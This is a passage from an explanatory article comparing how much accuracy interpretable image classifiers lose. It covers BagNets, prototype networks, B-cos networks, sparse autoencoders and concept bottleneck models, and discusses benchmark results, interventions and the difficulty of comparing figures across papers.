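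Slots also seem poorly matched to a task like CUB, where most photographs show one bird and the classes differ in small details of plumage and beak. A good slot model would separate the bird from the branch, which might stop the classifier from relying on the background. But the bird's slot would then have to hold every detail that distinguishes the species, and training to reconstruct the backbone's features doesn't ensure that the slot keeps those details.

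## What do models built from local patches, prototypes or sparse features lose?

Most evidence on disentangling comes from drawings and computer-rendered scenes. Researchers have tested four other readable designs on ordinary photographs, which makes the accuracy gaps of these designs easier to measure. Some designs constrain more of the model than others. A BagNet, for example, restricts the evidence the whole network can use, while a sparse autoencoder only rewrites an existing representation.

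### BagNets: evidence from one patch at a time

Brendel and Bethge made BagNets by slightly changing ResNet-50 (*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, 2019). ResNet-50 uses many 3-by-3 filters, which combine each position with its neighbours, so after dozens of layers each feature can depend on most of the image. A BagNet replaces many of the 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions, so each final feature depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

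The network turns each patch p into 2,048 features, h(p). A linear classifier with weights w_c then computes the patch's evidence for class c, and the class score is the average over all N patches:

score for c = (1/N) · Σ w_c · h(p).

Each patch contributes to the class score independently of the others. A patch showing a blue crown adds the same amount to the "indigo bunting" score whether the rest of the photograph shows a bird or a car park. A heat map of these amounts therefore shows exactly where the score came from, which a post-hoc saliency map can only estimate.

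Brendel and Bethge measured the top-5 accuracy of BagNets on ImageNet, which counts a prediction as correct if the right category is among the model's five highest scores. Accuracy was 87.6% with 33-pixel patches, 80.5% with 17-pixel patches (about the same as AlexNet), and lower still with 9-pixel patches. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%, roughly 5 points more than the 33-pixel version and 12 more than the 17-pixel version. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

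This gap comes from the small patches rather than the averaging, since an ordinary ResNet-50 also averages its features over positions before a linear classifier. A 33-by-33-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-by-224 image, which is enough to show an eye or a beak but not how the parts of a whole bird are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle would.

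A BagNet can do well on ImageNet despite its limits because the task rarely requires an understanding of layout. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs to destroy overall shapes but keep local textures, the accuracy of VGG-16, an older deep network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. A BagNet would probably lose much more accuracy on a task that depends on how parts fit together.

The heat maps make some errors easy to understand. BagNets often recognise a tench, a large fish, by the fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They recognise book jackets by their lettering, which led them to mistake a miniskirt for a book jacket in a photograph with prominent text. The maps also help identify which parts of an image matter to ordinary networks. Masking the 100 small squares that BagNet-33 rated most important reduced ResNet-50's confidence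 in its leading class to 0.29 on average. The best of four standard saliency methods reduced it only to 0.38, even though those methods had access to ResNet-50's internals. But a BagNet doesn't explain why a patch counts as evidence, because a deep network still computes the 2,048 features.

In vision transformers, whether averaging patch features lowers accuracy depends on how the backbone was trained. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) tested these networks, which divide an image into patches and compute each patch's features using information from all the others. With DINOv2, a classifier that used the network's single summary vector identified 89.49% of CUB birds correctly, compared with 68.55% for one that used the average of the patch features. The two were about equal with an ordinary supervised transformer, and the average did better with BEiT.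 Because these patch features already contain information from the whole image, a heat map over them wouldn't locate evidence as a BagNet's does.

### Prototypes: this part looks like that one

ProtoPNet, which *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced, lets the backbone use the whole image and constrains what happens afterwards. For a 224-by-224 photograph, the backbone produces a 7-by-7 grid with D numbers in each cell, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes. A prototype is also a list of D numbers. The model computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 cells, and converts it to a similarity:

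similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant such as 0.0001. An exact match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 9 scores 0.11. The model keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these maxima.

Besides rewarding correct answers, the training objective includes two terms that *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) explains. A clustering term encourages every image to have some part close to a prototype, and a separation term pushes images away from the prototypes of other classes. Training also replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph, so that a person can look at it. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, the model identifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars resemble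 those of clay-colored sparrows in the training set.

Rudin and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB as comparable to that of opaque models. In the original experiments, its accuracy was at most 3.5 points below that of the same backbone without prototypes. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) found that the original code used accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, and that neither ProtoPNet nor the extensions the paper examined used a separate validation set, so the published figures for these models are probably somewhat too high.

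Later results don't show steady progress. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, which lists the best reported accuracy for each method, gives 86.10% for one successor, ST-ProtoPNet, with a DenseNet-161 backbone. *Diverse by Design* (2026) used the same backbone and reported 81.57% for its new model, DAPL, or 81.69% when training also directed the prototypes towards the bird. Different cropping and tuning can easily produce differences of this size. The frozen DINOv2 backbone's 89.49% is about 8 points above DAPL, but DINOv2 is a different network with different training, so most of that difference may be unrelated to prototypes.

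A prototype model may match part of an image to a prototype when people see no resemblance between them. Brendel and Bethge objected early on that two images can have similar internal representations without sharing anything a person would call similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) confirmed this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* with two experiments on ProtoPNet, which showed that carefully constructed noise and JPEG compression artefacts could each cause misleading matches.

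Even a reasonable match can be ambiguous. If a blue wing matches a blue prototype, the match may depend on the colour, the shape or the texture of the feathers. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) added a measurement of how much each property contributes to a prototype's score. This helps, but it is a post-hoc explanation, and prototype models were attractive mainly because they didn't need one.

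The location can mislead too. When ProtoPNet enlarges its 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the photograph, the features in each cell can depend on a much larger area than the small square the cell seems to describe. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* addresses this by using a shallower network, and reports that its model still beat ProtoPNet and several of its successors.

Some prototypes aren't useful to a reader. In an example from *Diverse by Design*, five of ProtoPNet's prototypes matched the background and several others repeated the same wing pattern. A model's accuracy doesn't show how well people can read its prototypes. When *OPAL* (2026) removed two components from its own prototype model, accuracy on CUB fell only slightly, but the prototypes became much less consistent. They no longer reliably matched the same body part from one bird to the next, and they were less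 stable when the image changed slightly.

### B-cos networks: one linear map per image

A B-cos network changes the arithmetic throughout the model. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the products. The result equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, scale the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiply by an extra power of the cosine:

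B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. With B = 2, an input of length 10 that points exactly along the weights still gives 10, but a cosine of 0.5 gives 2.5 instead of 5, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 0.1 instead of 1. Since only inputs that resemble the weights produce large outputs, training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images and matter for the task.

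For any one photograph, the cosines are fixed numbers. Each layer then amounts to multiplication by a matrix, and the matrices for all L layers multiply into one:

f(x) = W_L(x) · … · W₁(x) · x = W(x) · x.

The row of W(x) for "indigo bunting" has a weight for every pixel value. Multiplying each weight by its pixel value gives that value's contribution, and the contributions add up to the score. Many ordinary networks have a similar matrix for each image, but people can rarely make sense of its weights, and it leaves out constants called biases that the network adds. B-cos networks have no biases. When Böhle and colleagues trained versions with biases, these sometimes accounted for most of the difference between the two highest-scoring classes. In the transformer versions, the pixel contributions don't fully account for the score, because the network also adds codes for each patch's position,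 which a map of the image doesn't include.

The matrix W(x) is exact only for the photograph it was computed from. If the bird turns its head, the cosines change and so does W(x), so a reader can't tell from the map how the model would classify a different photograph.

Training large models from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, started with ordinary trained networks, set B to 2, removed the biases and trained the networks further. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each version classified correctly with its top prediction.

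| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 80.9 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Vision transformer, base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| Large transformer with convolutional first layers | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 |

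With standard training, the 11 convolutional networks that Böhle and colleagues built from scratch lost 0.2 to 2.0 points of accuracy. Two versions of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, lost 4.4 and 5.0 points. Böhle and colleagues attribute the larger losses partly to a training recipe that other researchers had tuned for the ordinary ConvNeXt. Small transformers lost the most, and large ones lost almost nothing.

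Conversion improved on the original network in five of 12 cases. These gains can't be attributed to the constraint, because the converted networks had up to 90 more passes through the training data. The result also depends on how long the original was trained. In the two ResNet-50 rows, the converted network beat the version with standard training by 0.4 points but fell 3.6 points short of the version with longer training. Longer training from scratch reduced that gap to 1.4 points, so much of the 3.6 probably comes from the conversion procedure.

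Raising the exponent B trades accuracy for readability. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories, increasing B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4% but made the contribution maps better at locating the relevant object.

Böhle and colleagues tested this by arranging nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the right photograph. For the B-cos version of ResNet-50, the share was 90.2%, about 63 points higher than when they applied a common post-hoc method to the ordinary network. But a faithful map can still be hard to understand. Some B-cos networks learned to use the edges of the image in place of the missing biases. Their maps correctly showed evidence for every class along the top edge, which gave a reader no information about the object. The researchers had to change the training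 targets to prevent this.

Results on medical images are less encouraging. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025), the built-in maps overlapped with the annotated areas by only 1.6%, and a modified network raised this to 4.6%. GradCAM, a post-hoc method that produces coarse heat maps, reached 15.6% on an ordinary network. Overlap with an annotation doesn't measure faithfulness, since a model may use evidence elsewhere in the X-ray. Still, GradCAM's less exact map may be more helpful to a doctor who wants to see the diseased area.

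### Sparse autoencoders: rewriting a finished representation

A sparse autoencoder needs no change to the vision model. Researchers collect the representations that a trained model computes for many image patches and fit a small network to them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turned each list of 768 numbers, x, into 8,192 feature strengths, z, most of which should be zero. A decoder then computes an approximation x̂ from z. Training minimises

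(average squared difference between x and x̂) + λ · (average size of the entries of z).

A larger λ gives sparser features and usually a worse reconstruction. Other versions fix the number of active features directly. For example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) keeps the k strongest features at each layer of a transformer.

Fitting the autoencoder doesn't change the vision model's accuracy, because the model still uses the original activations x. Its predictions therefore also depend on what the features miss, which is the reconstruction error x − x̂. To measure how much this matters, researchers replace x with x̂ at the chosen layer and run the remaining layers as usual. The drop in accuracy shows how much the model loses when it relies on the readable features alone. A related test trains a new classifier directly on the feature activations z.

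Many papers report how well x̂ matches x, which doesn't show whether x̂ keeps the details needed to predict the label. The aircraft study reports an explained variance of 0.9978, meaning that the reconstruction missed 0.22% of the variation in x. If the direction separating two similar aircraft accounts for 0.1% of the variation, the autoencoder could lose that direction completely and still achieve this score. Like the β-VAE's objective, squared error takes no account of how much a detail matters for the label.

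*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) measured ImageNet accuracy with different numbers of active concepts. A standard autoencoder reached 63.67% with all 49,152 concepts available but only 34.87% with 50. The new method, which adjusts the number of active concepts to each input, reached 65.09% with all concepts available and 59.95% with 50. The limit of 50 concepts lowered accuracy by about 29 points with the older method and 5 with the newer one. With ten concepts, the new method's accuracy fell to 42.13%.

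The loss seems to come from sparsity itself. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on the features of many autoencoders, then repeated this without the activation function, which sets most features to zero. Accuracy rose for the sparsest models. Setting most features to zero makes the features readable but also discards information. Without that step, the encoder is just a linear map into a larger space, which can preserve everything in its input x, as in the concept models that worked with random letters for names.

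The best recent result comes from *CFM*, by Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. They smoothed the patch features of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, so that patches showing similar things had similar features. They then fitted an autoencoder with 8,192 concepts, of which about 12 are active in each patch. The system names the concepts automatically and shows where in the image each one is active.

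They tested the reconstruction on segmentation, where the model assigns every part of an image to a category such as "road" or "sheep". The original features averaged 41.4 across eight benchmarks, where 100 would mean perfect overlap with the annotations, and the reconstructed features averaged 41.3. Differences on individual benchmarks ranged from a loss of 0.9 points on street scenes to a gain of 0.6 on another collection.

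Wittenmayer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the concept strengths. It reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 55.4% on Places365, a collection of scenes. A linear probe on CLIP reached 80.2% on ImageNet and 55.1% on Places365. The comparison slightly favours the concepts, because the classifier received both the maximum and the average strength of each one, and so had far more inputs than the probe.

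A reader gains concept names and locations, though neither is perfect. In a study of about 1,000 concepts, people rated more than half as mostly or completely consistent but found a large minority less clear. A larger dictionary of concepts raised classification accuracy but lowered one measure of consistency, so some trade-off remains within the design. idw's press release *When AI reveals what it sees* (November 2026) uses the diagnosis of a malignant mole to explain why such a model would be useful. But the accuracy tests used everyday photographs and street scenes, so it isn't clear that the accuracy gap would be as small for moles.

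CFM also replaces features only at the end of the backbone, where no later layers can magnify the errors. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) instead predicts the output of certain transformer blocks from sparse features of the same and earlier layers, so that the predictions can replace the blocks. This would make more of the computation readable, but it also gives small errors more chances to accumulate.

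### Why small patches cost the most

The gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the BagNet figures allow five guesses per image and most of the prototype results come from birds. Even so, restricting a model to small patches appears to reduce accuracy the most, because a BagNet ignores how parts are arranged and so can't learn to tell apart two categories that differ only in that arrangement.

The tiny B-cos transformer lost 10.3 points of accuracy when trained from scratch, but 1.0 when produced by conversion. An accurate B-cos version of that network was therefore possible, but ordinary training hadn't produced it. Better training can fix this kind of loss, but it can't make a BagNet use larger image patches.

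Models that use prototypes or sparse autoencoders usually lose little accuracy because the backbone can still combine evidence from the whole image. As in a concept bottleneck, though, we can't read the steps from pixels to a wing bar or a turtle shell. A model with sparse features loses much more accuracy when its designer allows only a few of them, as the fall to 42% with ten concepts shows.

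## How much accuracy do concept bottleneck models lose?

In a concept bottleneck model, the designer usually chooses the named concepts before training, whereas researchers using a sparse autoencoder find the features first and name them afterwards.

In 2009, researchers identified faces and animals through named attributes, but networks that learned to go straight from pixels to labels soon overtook this approach. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They resized one layer of an ordinary deep network so that it had one number per concept, and trained that layer to match human annotations.

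### Training the two stages

The first stage, g, takes a photograph x and predicts its annotated concepts c. The second stage, f, predicts the species y from the concepts, so the model's answer is f(g(x)). In Koh and colleagues' bird model, g is a deep network and f is a single linear layer.

Independent training fits the two stages separately. Here f learns from the human annotations, so it never encounters g's mistakes until the model is in use. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions. If g often confuses grey wings with brown ones, f can learn to give wing colour less weight. Joint training fits both stages at once, by minimising the following sum over the training photographs i and the concepts j:

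Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

L_Y is the penalty for errors about the species, and L_C is the penalty for errors about a concept. When λ is close to 0, the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer whose numbers need not match the concept names. When λ is very large, joint training resembles sequential training. At intermediate values, training can move the concept scores slightly away from the annotations if that helps to identify the species. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for birds. This weight applies to each of 112 concepts, so the average concept penalty has a weight of 1.12, slightly more than the species penalty.

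### Correcting one concept

The bottleneck allows interventions, in which a person corrects a concept score and the model predicts again. Suppose a shadow falls across an indigo bunting's wing and the model mistakes the shadow for brown wing bars. The numbers in this example are invented, and a real model would have many more concepts and species.

| Concept | Score | Weight for indigo bunting | Weight for blue grosbeak |
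|---|---|---|---|
| Blue crown | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Brown wing bars | 0.8 | −2 | 2 |
| Cone-shaped bill | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the scores by the weights and adding the results gives totals of 1.1 for the bunting and 3.4 for the grosbeak, a similar blue bird that does have brown wing bars. The model therefore answers "blue grosbeak". If a birdwatcher notices the shadow and sets the second score to 0, the totals become 2.7 and 1.8, and the answer changes to "indigo bunting". The birdwatcher can make this correction without knowing either species, as long as they know what a brown wing bar looks like.

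Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by using the dataset's annotations in place of a person. For birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the body part was visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of concepts. The researchers call these results optimistic because people make mistakes about concepts too. They also tested the method on a model that grades the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

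Independently trained models gained the most from corrections, since their second stage had learned from true annotations. In the sequential and joint bird models, the second stage, f, receives raw scores instead of probabilities. No raw score obviously means "absent", so Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of the training scores for an absent concept and the 95th for a present one. A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections than one that passed on raw scores, but was less accurate without them (77.6% compared with 80.1%). On the X-rays, a joint model with a very small λ became slightly worse when the researchers replaced its concept scores with the true values, because its second stage had learned to use scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

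### The results in 2020

The table gives the results without any corrections. For X-rays the figure is the root mean square error, so lower is better.

| Model | Bird accuracy (%) | X-ray error |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 82.5 | 0.441 |
| Joint | 80.1 | 0.418 |
| Independent | 76.0 | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7 | 0.418 |

On birds, the accuracy gap was 2.4 points with joint training and almost 7 with sequential training. On X-rays, the concept models did slightly better than the unconstrained one. Radiologists grade the X-rays by signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the concepts describe those same signs, so they leave out little that the grade depends on. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the unconstrained model.

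Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the better results, based on a simplified case in which both stages are linear and the label depends on the input only through the concepts. With k concepts, d input values, and noise variances σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the label, they compare how far each model's error exceeds the unavoidable minimum. As the training set grows,

(excess error of the independent bottleneck) / (excess error of the unconstrained model) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

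If there are 20 times as many inputs as concepts, and the label is 10 times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most (0.5 + 1)/(10 + 1), or about 14%. A short list of clean concepts can help considerably. But the formula assumes a complete list of concepts, and a list of bird attributes may be incomplete.

The gap also depends on the test photographs. Koh and colleagues cut out the birds and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as forest paths, then reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The unconstrained model was 37.3% accurate and the joint model 51.8%. Many species share each concept, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the concept detectors relied less on the background. The test was artificial, and the researchers don't expect every list of concepts to give the same protection.

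### Concepts written by language models

These early models needed people to annotate the training photographs, which is expensive for 200 species and impractical for most larger collections. Since about 2023, many researchers have instead used a language model, such as GPT-3, to list useful features for each class. They then score each photograph for these features with a vision–language model such as CLIP, which converts images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. The score for "blue crown" is the cosine of the angle between the photograph's list and the phrase's list, usually rescaled. One widely used version, Label-free CBM, trains a concept layer on any backbone to reproduce such scores.

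A language model suggests concepts without being shown the photographs, however, so some may be impossible to check in them. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found "warm to the touch" in a list of concepts for images of skin lesions. Other concepts may be visible to a person but hard for the backbone to detect.

### The gap on the same backbone

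Tapli and colleagues measured the accuracy gap under matched conditions with their framework, CBM-Suite. A small network learns to turn the backbone's representation into concept scores like those from a vision–language model, and a linear classifier predicts the label from these scores. The small network includes a non-linear step, so it can't merge with the classifier into an ordinary linear probe. Such merging had let random strings work as concepts. In one set of runs on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the non-linear step lowered accuracy from 87.96% to 82.27%. Some of the accuracy of earlier concept models may therefore have come from a design in which the concepts had little effect on the predictions.

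To recover some of the loss, Tapli and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The model to imitate, called the teacher, is the linear probe on the same backbone. An ordinary training label identifies a photograph only as an indigo bunting. A teacher might give 80% to indigo bunting, 15% to blue grosbeak and 5% to lazuli bunting, which is also information about which species look alike. Before computing these probabilities, the method divides both models' scores by a temperature T. With T = 2, the setting for ImageNet100, the teacher's probabilities in this example become 59%, 26% and 15%, so the less likely species have more influence. Training then minimises

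α × (error on the true labels + penalty on the classifier's weights) + β × T² × (divergence from the teacher's probabilities),

where α and β set the balance between the two goals.

The table gives the percentage of photographs that each model classified correctly with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Model | ImageNet100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 91.30 | 47.33 |
| Concept model | 82.27 | 33.64 |
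| Concept model with distillation | 85.47 | 35.44 |

Distillation closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet100, leaving 5.8 points, but only an eighth of the gap on Places365, leaving 11.9 points. It changes how the final classifier uses the concept scores but not the scores themselves, so it can't restore information they have lost.

These runs used concept scores from SAIL, a vision–language model. Tapli and colleagues then tried four backbones with four vision–language models on ImageNet100, all with distillation. The table shows the accuracy gap for each combination, in percentage points.

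| Backbone | Linear probe accuracy (%) | CLIP | SAIL | FLAIR | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30 | 2.14 | 5.74 | 4.30 | 1.18 |
| DINOv2 | 92.72 | 0.50 | 3.44 | 3.04 | 0.98 |
| Franca | 94.10 | 0.44 | 5.70 | 4.02 | 0.42 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56 | 0.72 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 0.42 |

The best concept model combined the Perception Encoder, a strong backbone from 2025, with SigLIP as the scorer. It reached 96.14%, compared with 96.56% for the probe. Much of the improvement came from changing the scorer. Replacing SAIL with SigLIP on the old ResNet-50 reduced the gap with the probe from 5.7 points to 1.2, and upgrading the backbone then reduced it to 0.4.

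That last gap in percentage points shrank mainly because the stronger backbone made fewer errors to begin with. The concept layer increased both backbones' errors by nearly the same proportion. With SigLIP, it raised the ResNet-50's error rate from 8.70% to 9.88%, a relative increase of 14%, and the Perception Encoder's from 3.44% to 3.86%, a relative increase of 12%.

The scorers with the smallest accuracy gaps may not have the most meaningful scores. Tapli and colleagues used entropy to measure how strongly each scorer concentrated on a few concepts per image, with lower entropy meaning more concentration. On ImageNet100, SAIL's entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for terms from Roman law. CLIP's was 4.48 for both, although its accuracy gap was smaller than SAIL's on every backbone. FLAIR doesn't fit this pattern, because it also separated the two lists poorly but had large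 gaps. Still, a small accuracy gap doesn't guarantee that the scores match their concept names, and Tapli and colleagues say that their distilled models still need testing for leakage.

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) also compares models that use the same backbone. Its method, PCBM-ReD, approximates CLIP's representation of an image as a weighted sum of a few concept phrases, discards whatever the sum can't express, and trains a linear classifier on what remains. Across 11 classification tasks with a large CLIP backbone, its accuracy averaged 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for the linear probe. It beat the probe by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 0.3 on CUB. However, the method chooses phrases that reproduce the representation as closely as possible, so its accuracy mainly shows that the phrases preserve information.

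### Why some tasks lose more

The other concept models that Gong and colleagues compared lost much more accuracy on some tasks than on others. LaBo, which uses concepts written by a language model, matched the linear probe on ImageNet but lost 4.4 points on a texture dataset. Res-CBM lost 0.9 points on ImageNet and 9.4 on identifying aircraft types. Words probably describe the differences between a dog and a teapot better than those between two weaves of cloth or two versions of the same aircraft.

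The level of detail in the concept list can affect accuracy far more than the backbone does. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compares plain concept bottlenecks with unconstrained networks on six datasets. On ImageNet, both reached 77% in a single training run, and on a set of animal photographs they were within a point of each other. On CUB, the concept model reached 65% and the unconstrained network 80%. On a task that involves adding handwritten digits, the concept model reached 23% and the unconstrained network 94%. The researchers had deliberately given the concept model only coarse concepts, such as roughly how large each digit is, and withheld precise ones such as "the first digit is 6", so it couldn't reliably work out the sum.

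Hill and colleagues also tested concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector of numbers instead of a single score. These models reached 92% accuracy on the digits with the same coarse concepts. The vectors evidently contained details that the concept names left out, and the researchers extracted finer concepts from them. Using vectors recovers the accuracy, but someone who reads only the concept probabilities no longer sees everything the prediction depends on.

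### Accuracy with only a few concepts

A small accuracy gap has limited value if each prediction depends on thousands of concepts. The list that Tapli and colleagues used for ImageNet100 has 4,751 concepts. Concept bottleneck models therefore face a second trade-off, between accuracy and the number of concepts that contribute to a prediction.

De Santis and colleagues propose a way to count them. For a given image and class, the contribution of concept k is the size of its score times its weight:

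u_k = | score_k × weight_k |.

The count is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions make up at least 95% of the total. Averaging this count over all images and classes gives the number of contributing concepts. In one of their examples, the model recognises a bird called the great grey shrike mainly from its "black mask across eyes", which contributes 4.64. Its grey body with white underparts adds 1.75, its white wing bars 1.60, its dark cap 0.30 and its black wings 0.23, for a total of 8.52. The three largest contributions make up 93.8% of the total and the four largest make up 97.3%, so the count is four. Designers can lower the average by penalising the classifier's weights more strongly, but this usually lowers accuracy too.

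Their own model, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the network it is meant to replace. A sparse autoencoder finds features in the trained backbone. GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, names each feature by comparing ten images that activate it strongly with ten that don't, then checks about 1,000 images for the named concept. The researchers use these annotations to train a new concept layer, which is followed by a sparse linear classifier. They train new detectors to match the names, instead of using the autoencoder's features directly, because they consider each name only a hypothesis about what a feature detects.

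The table compares M-CBM with competing methods at classifying birds, seven types of skin lesion, and ImageNet images. "Average" is the mean accuracy across the settings of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 contributing concepts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | CUB, 5 concepts | CUB, average | Skin, 5 concepts | Skin, average | ImageNet, 5 concepts | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
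| Unconstrained | 76.67 | 76.67 | 79.37 | 79.37 | 76.15 | 76.15 |
| M-CBM | 73.70 | 74.18 | 72.75 | 75.51 | 72.18 | 73.64 |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.12 | 72.25 | 64.55 | 72.61 | – | – |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08 | 71.09 | 61.44 | 67.55 | 62.20 | 69.08 |
| DN-CBM, transformer | 48.12 | 66.19 | 43.92 | 56.08 | 60.23 | 69.98 |

VLG-CBM uses an object detector to find concepts in the images. De Santis and colleagues modified it because the original checked each concept only on images of certain classes, which leaked the labels. Running the modified version on ImageNet would have taken about 300 days on one GPU. DN-CBM takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder on CLIP.

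With five contributing concepts, M-CBM's accuracy gap was 3.0 points on birds, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions. The skin data contain many more ordinary moles than rare lesions, so the researchers also calculated accuracy with every type weighted equally, which gave a gap of 5.2 points. In MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026), De Santis says that black-box models "still outperform ours".

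Limiting the number of concepts hurt some models much more than others. On birds, Label-free CBM was 15.6 points less accurate than M-CBM with five concepts. With 10 to 30 concepts, Label-free CBM averaged about 73.7% and M-CBM about 74.3%. A model can apparently compensate for poorly chosen concepts by combining more of them. But using more concepts also allows more leakage, and with ten or more, M-CBM was only about as accurate on birds as a version that used random words as concepts.

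The gap also depends on which model annotates the concepts. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, accuracy with five concepts fell by 2.3 points on bird images and by 15.4 on ImageNet. The open model gave many features similar, generic names, which left 1,768 distinct concepts for ImageNet instead of 2,648. The backbone was the same, so a considerable part of the measured trade-off can come from the quality of the concept labels.

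A short explanation makes errors easier to find. In one skin image, M-CBM wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Setting that concept's score to zero corrected the prediction. A doctor would have much more trouble finding the mistake among hundreds of small contributions.

### Can results from different papers be compared?

Researchers often take a competing method's accuracy from an earlier paper, even when that paper used a different backbone. This can be unreliable, as the reported accuracy of Label-free CBM on CUB shows. The table lists its accuracy in four papers, alongside that of the unconstrained model or linear probe from the same paper, if reported.

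| Source | Label-free CBM (%) | Baseline (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Santis and colleagues, 5 concepts | 58.1 | 76.7 | 18.6 |
| De Santis and colleagues, average | 71.1 | 76.7 | 5.6 |
| Gong and colleagues | 62.4 | 72.1 | 9.7 |
| Tapli and colleagues, quoting the original paper | 74.3 | – | – |
| Hill and colleagues | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Reported accuracy for the same method on the same bird dataset therefore ranges from 58% to 80%. Comparing each result with the baseline in the same paper removes some of the effect of the backbone, but the gap still ranges from 0 to 18.6 points. A fair comparison also has to match the number of contributing concepts, because changing that number changed the gap by 13 points within a single paper.

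DN-CBM's results show the same problem. With CLIP's version of ResNet-50, it scored 68.4% on CUB in tests by Gong and colleagues, but only 38.2% with five contributing concepts in tests by De Santis and colleagues. The latter group also compared it with an unconstrained network trained specifically on birds, which reached 76.7%. A linear probe on DN-CBM's own backbone reaches 72.1%, so about 4.5 points of its apparent loss come from the choice of baseline.

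Differences between backbones can be larger still. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, Tapli and colleagues list 92.50% accuracy for their best model, which used the Perception Encoder, and 65.13% for Label-free CBM. Gong and colleagues list the same 65.13% for Label-free CBM with CLIP's ResNet-50 backbone. A linear probe reaches 70.10% on that backbone and 87.48% on the larger CLIP backbone. Changing the backbone therefore raises the probe's accuracy by 17 points, more than three times the 5 points that Label-free CBM loses to the probe on ResNet-50.

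## When a concept model is accurate, do its concepts do the work?

A concept model can be as accurate as an unconstrained one without relying on the concepts it displays. Suppose it is given a photograph of an indigo bunting, scores "blue crown" highly and names the right species. A reader will assume that the blue crown led to the answer. But the label predictor may also receive other information about the photograph, and might have given the same answer whatever the crown score. Even if the prediction does depend on that score, the score may not be based on the crown. For instance, the network may recognise a bunting by its bill, and score "blue crown" highly because the buntings in its training data had blue crowns.

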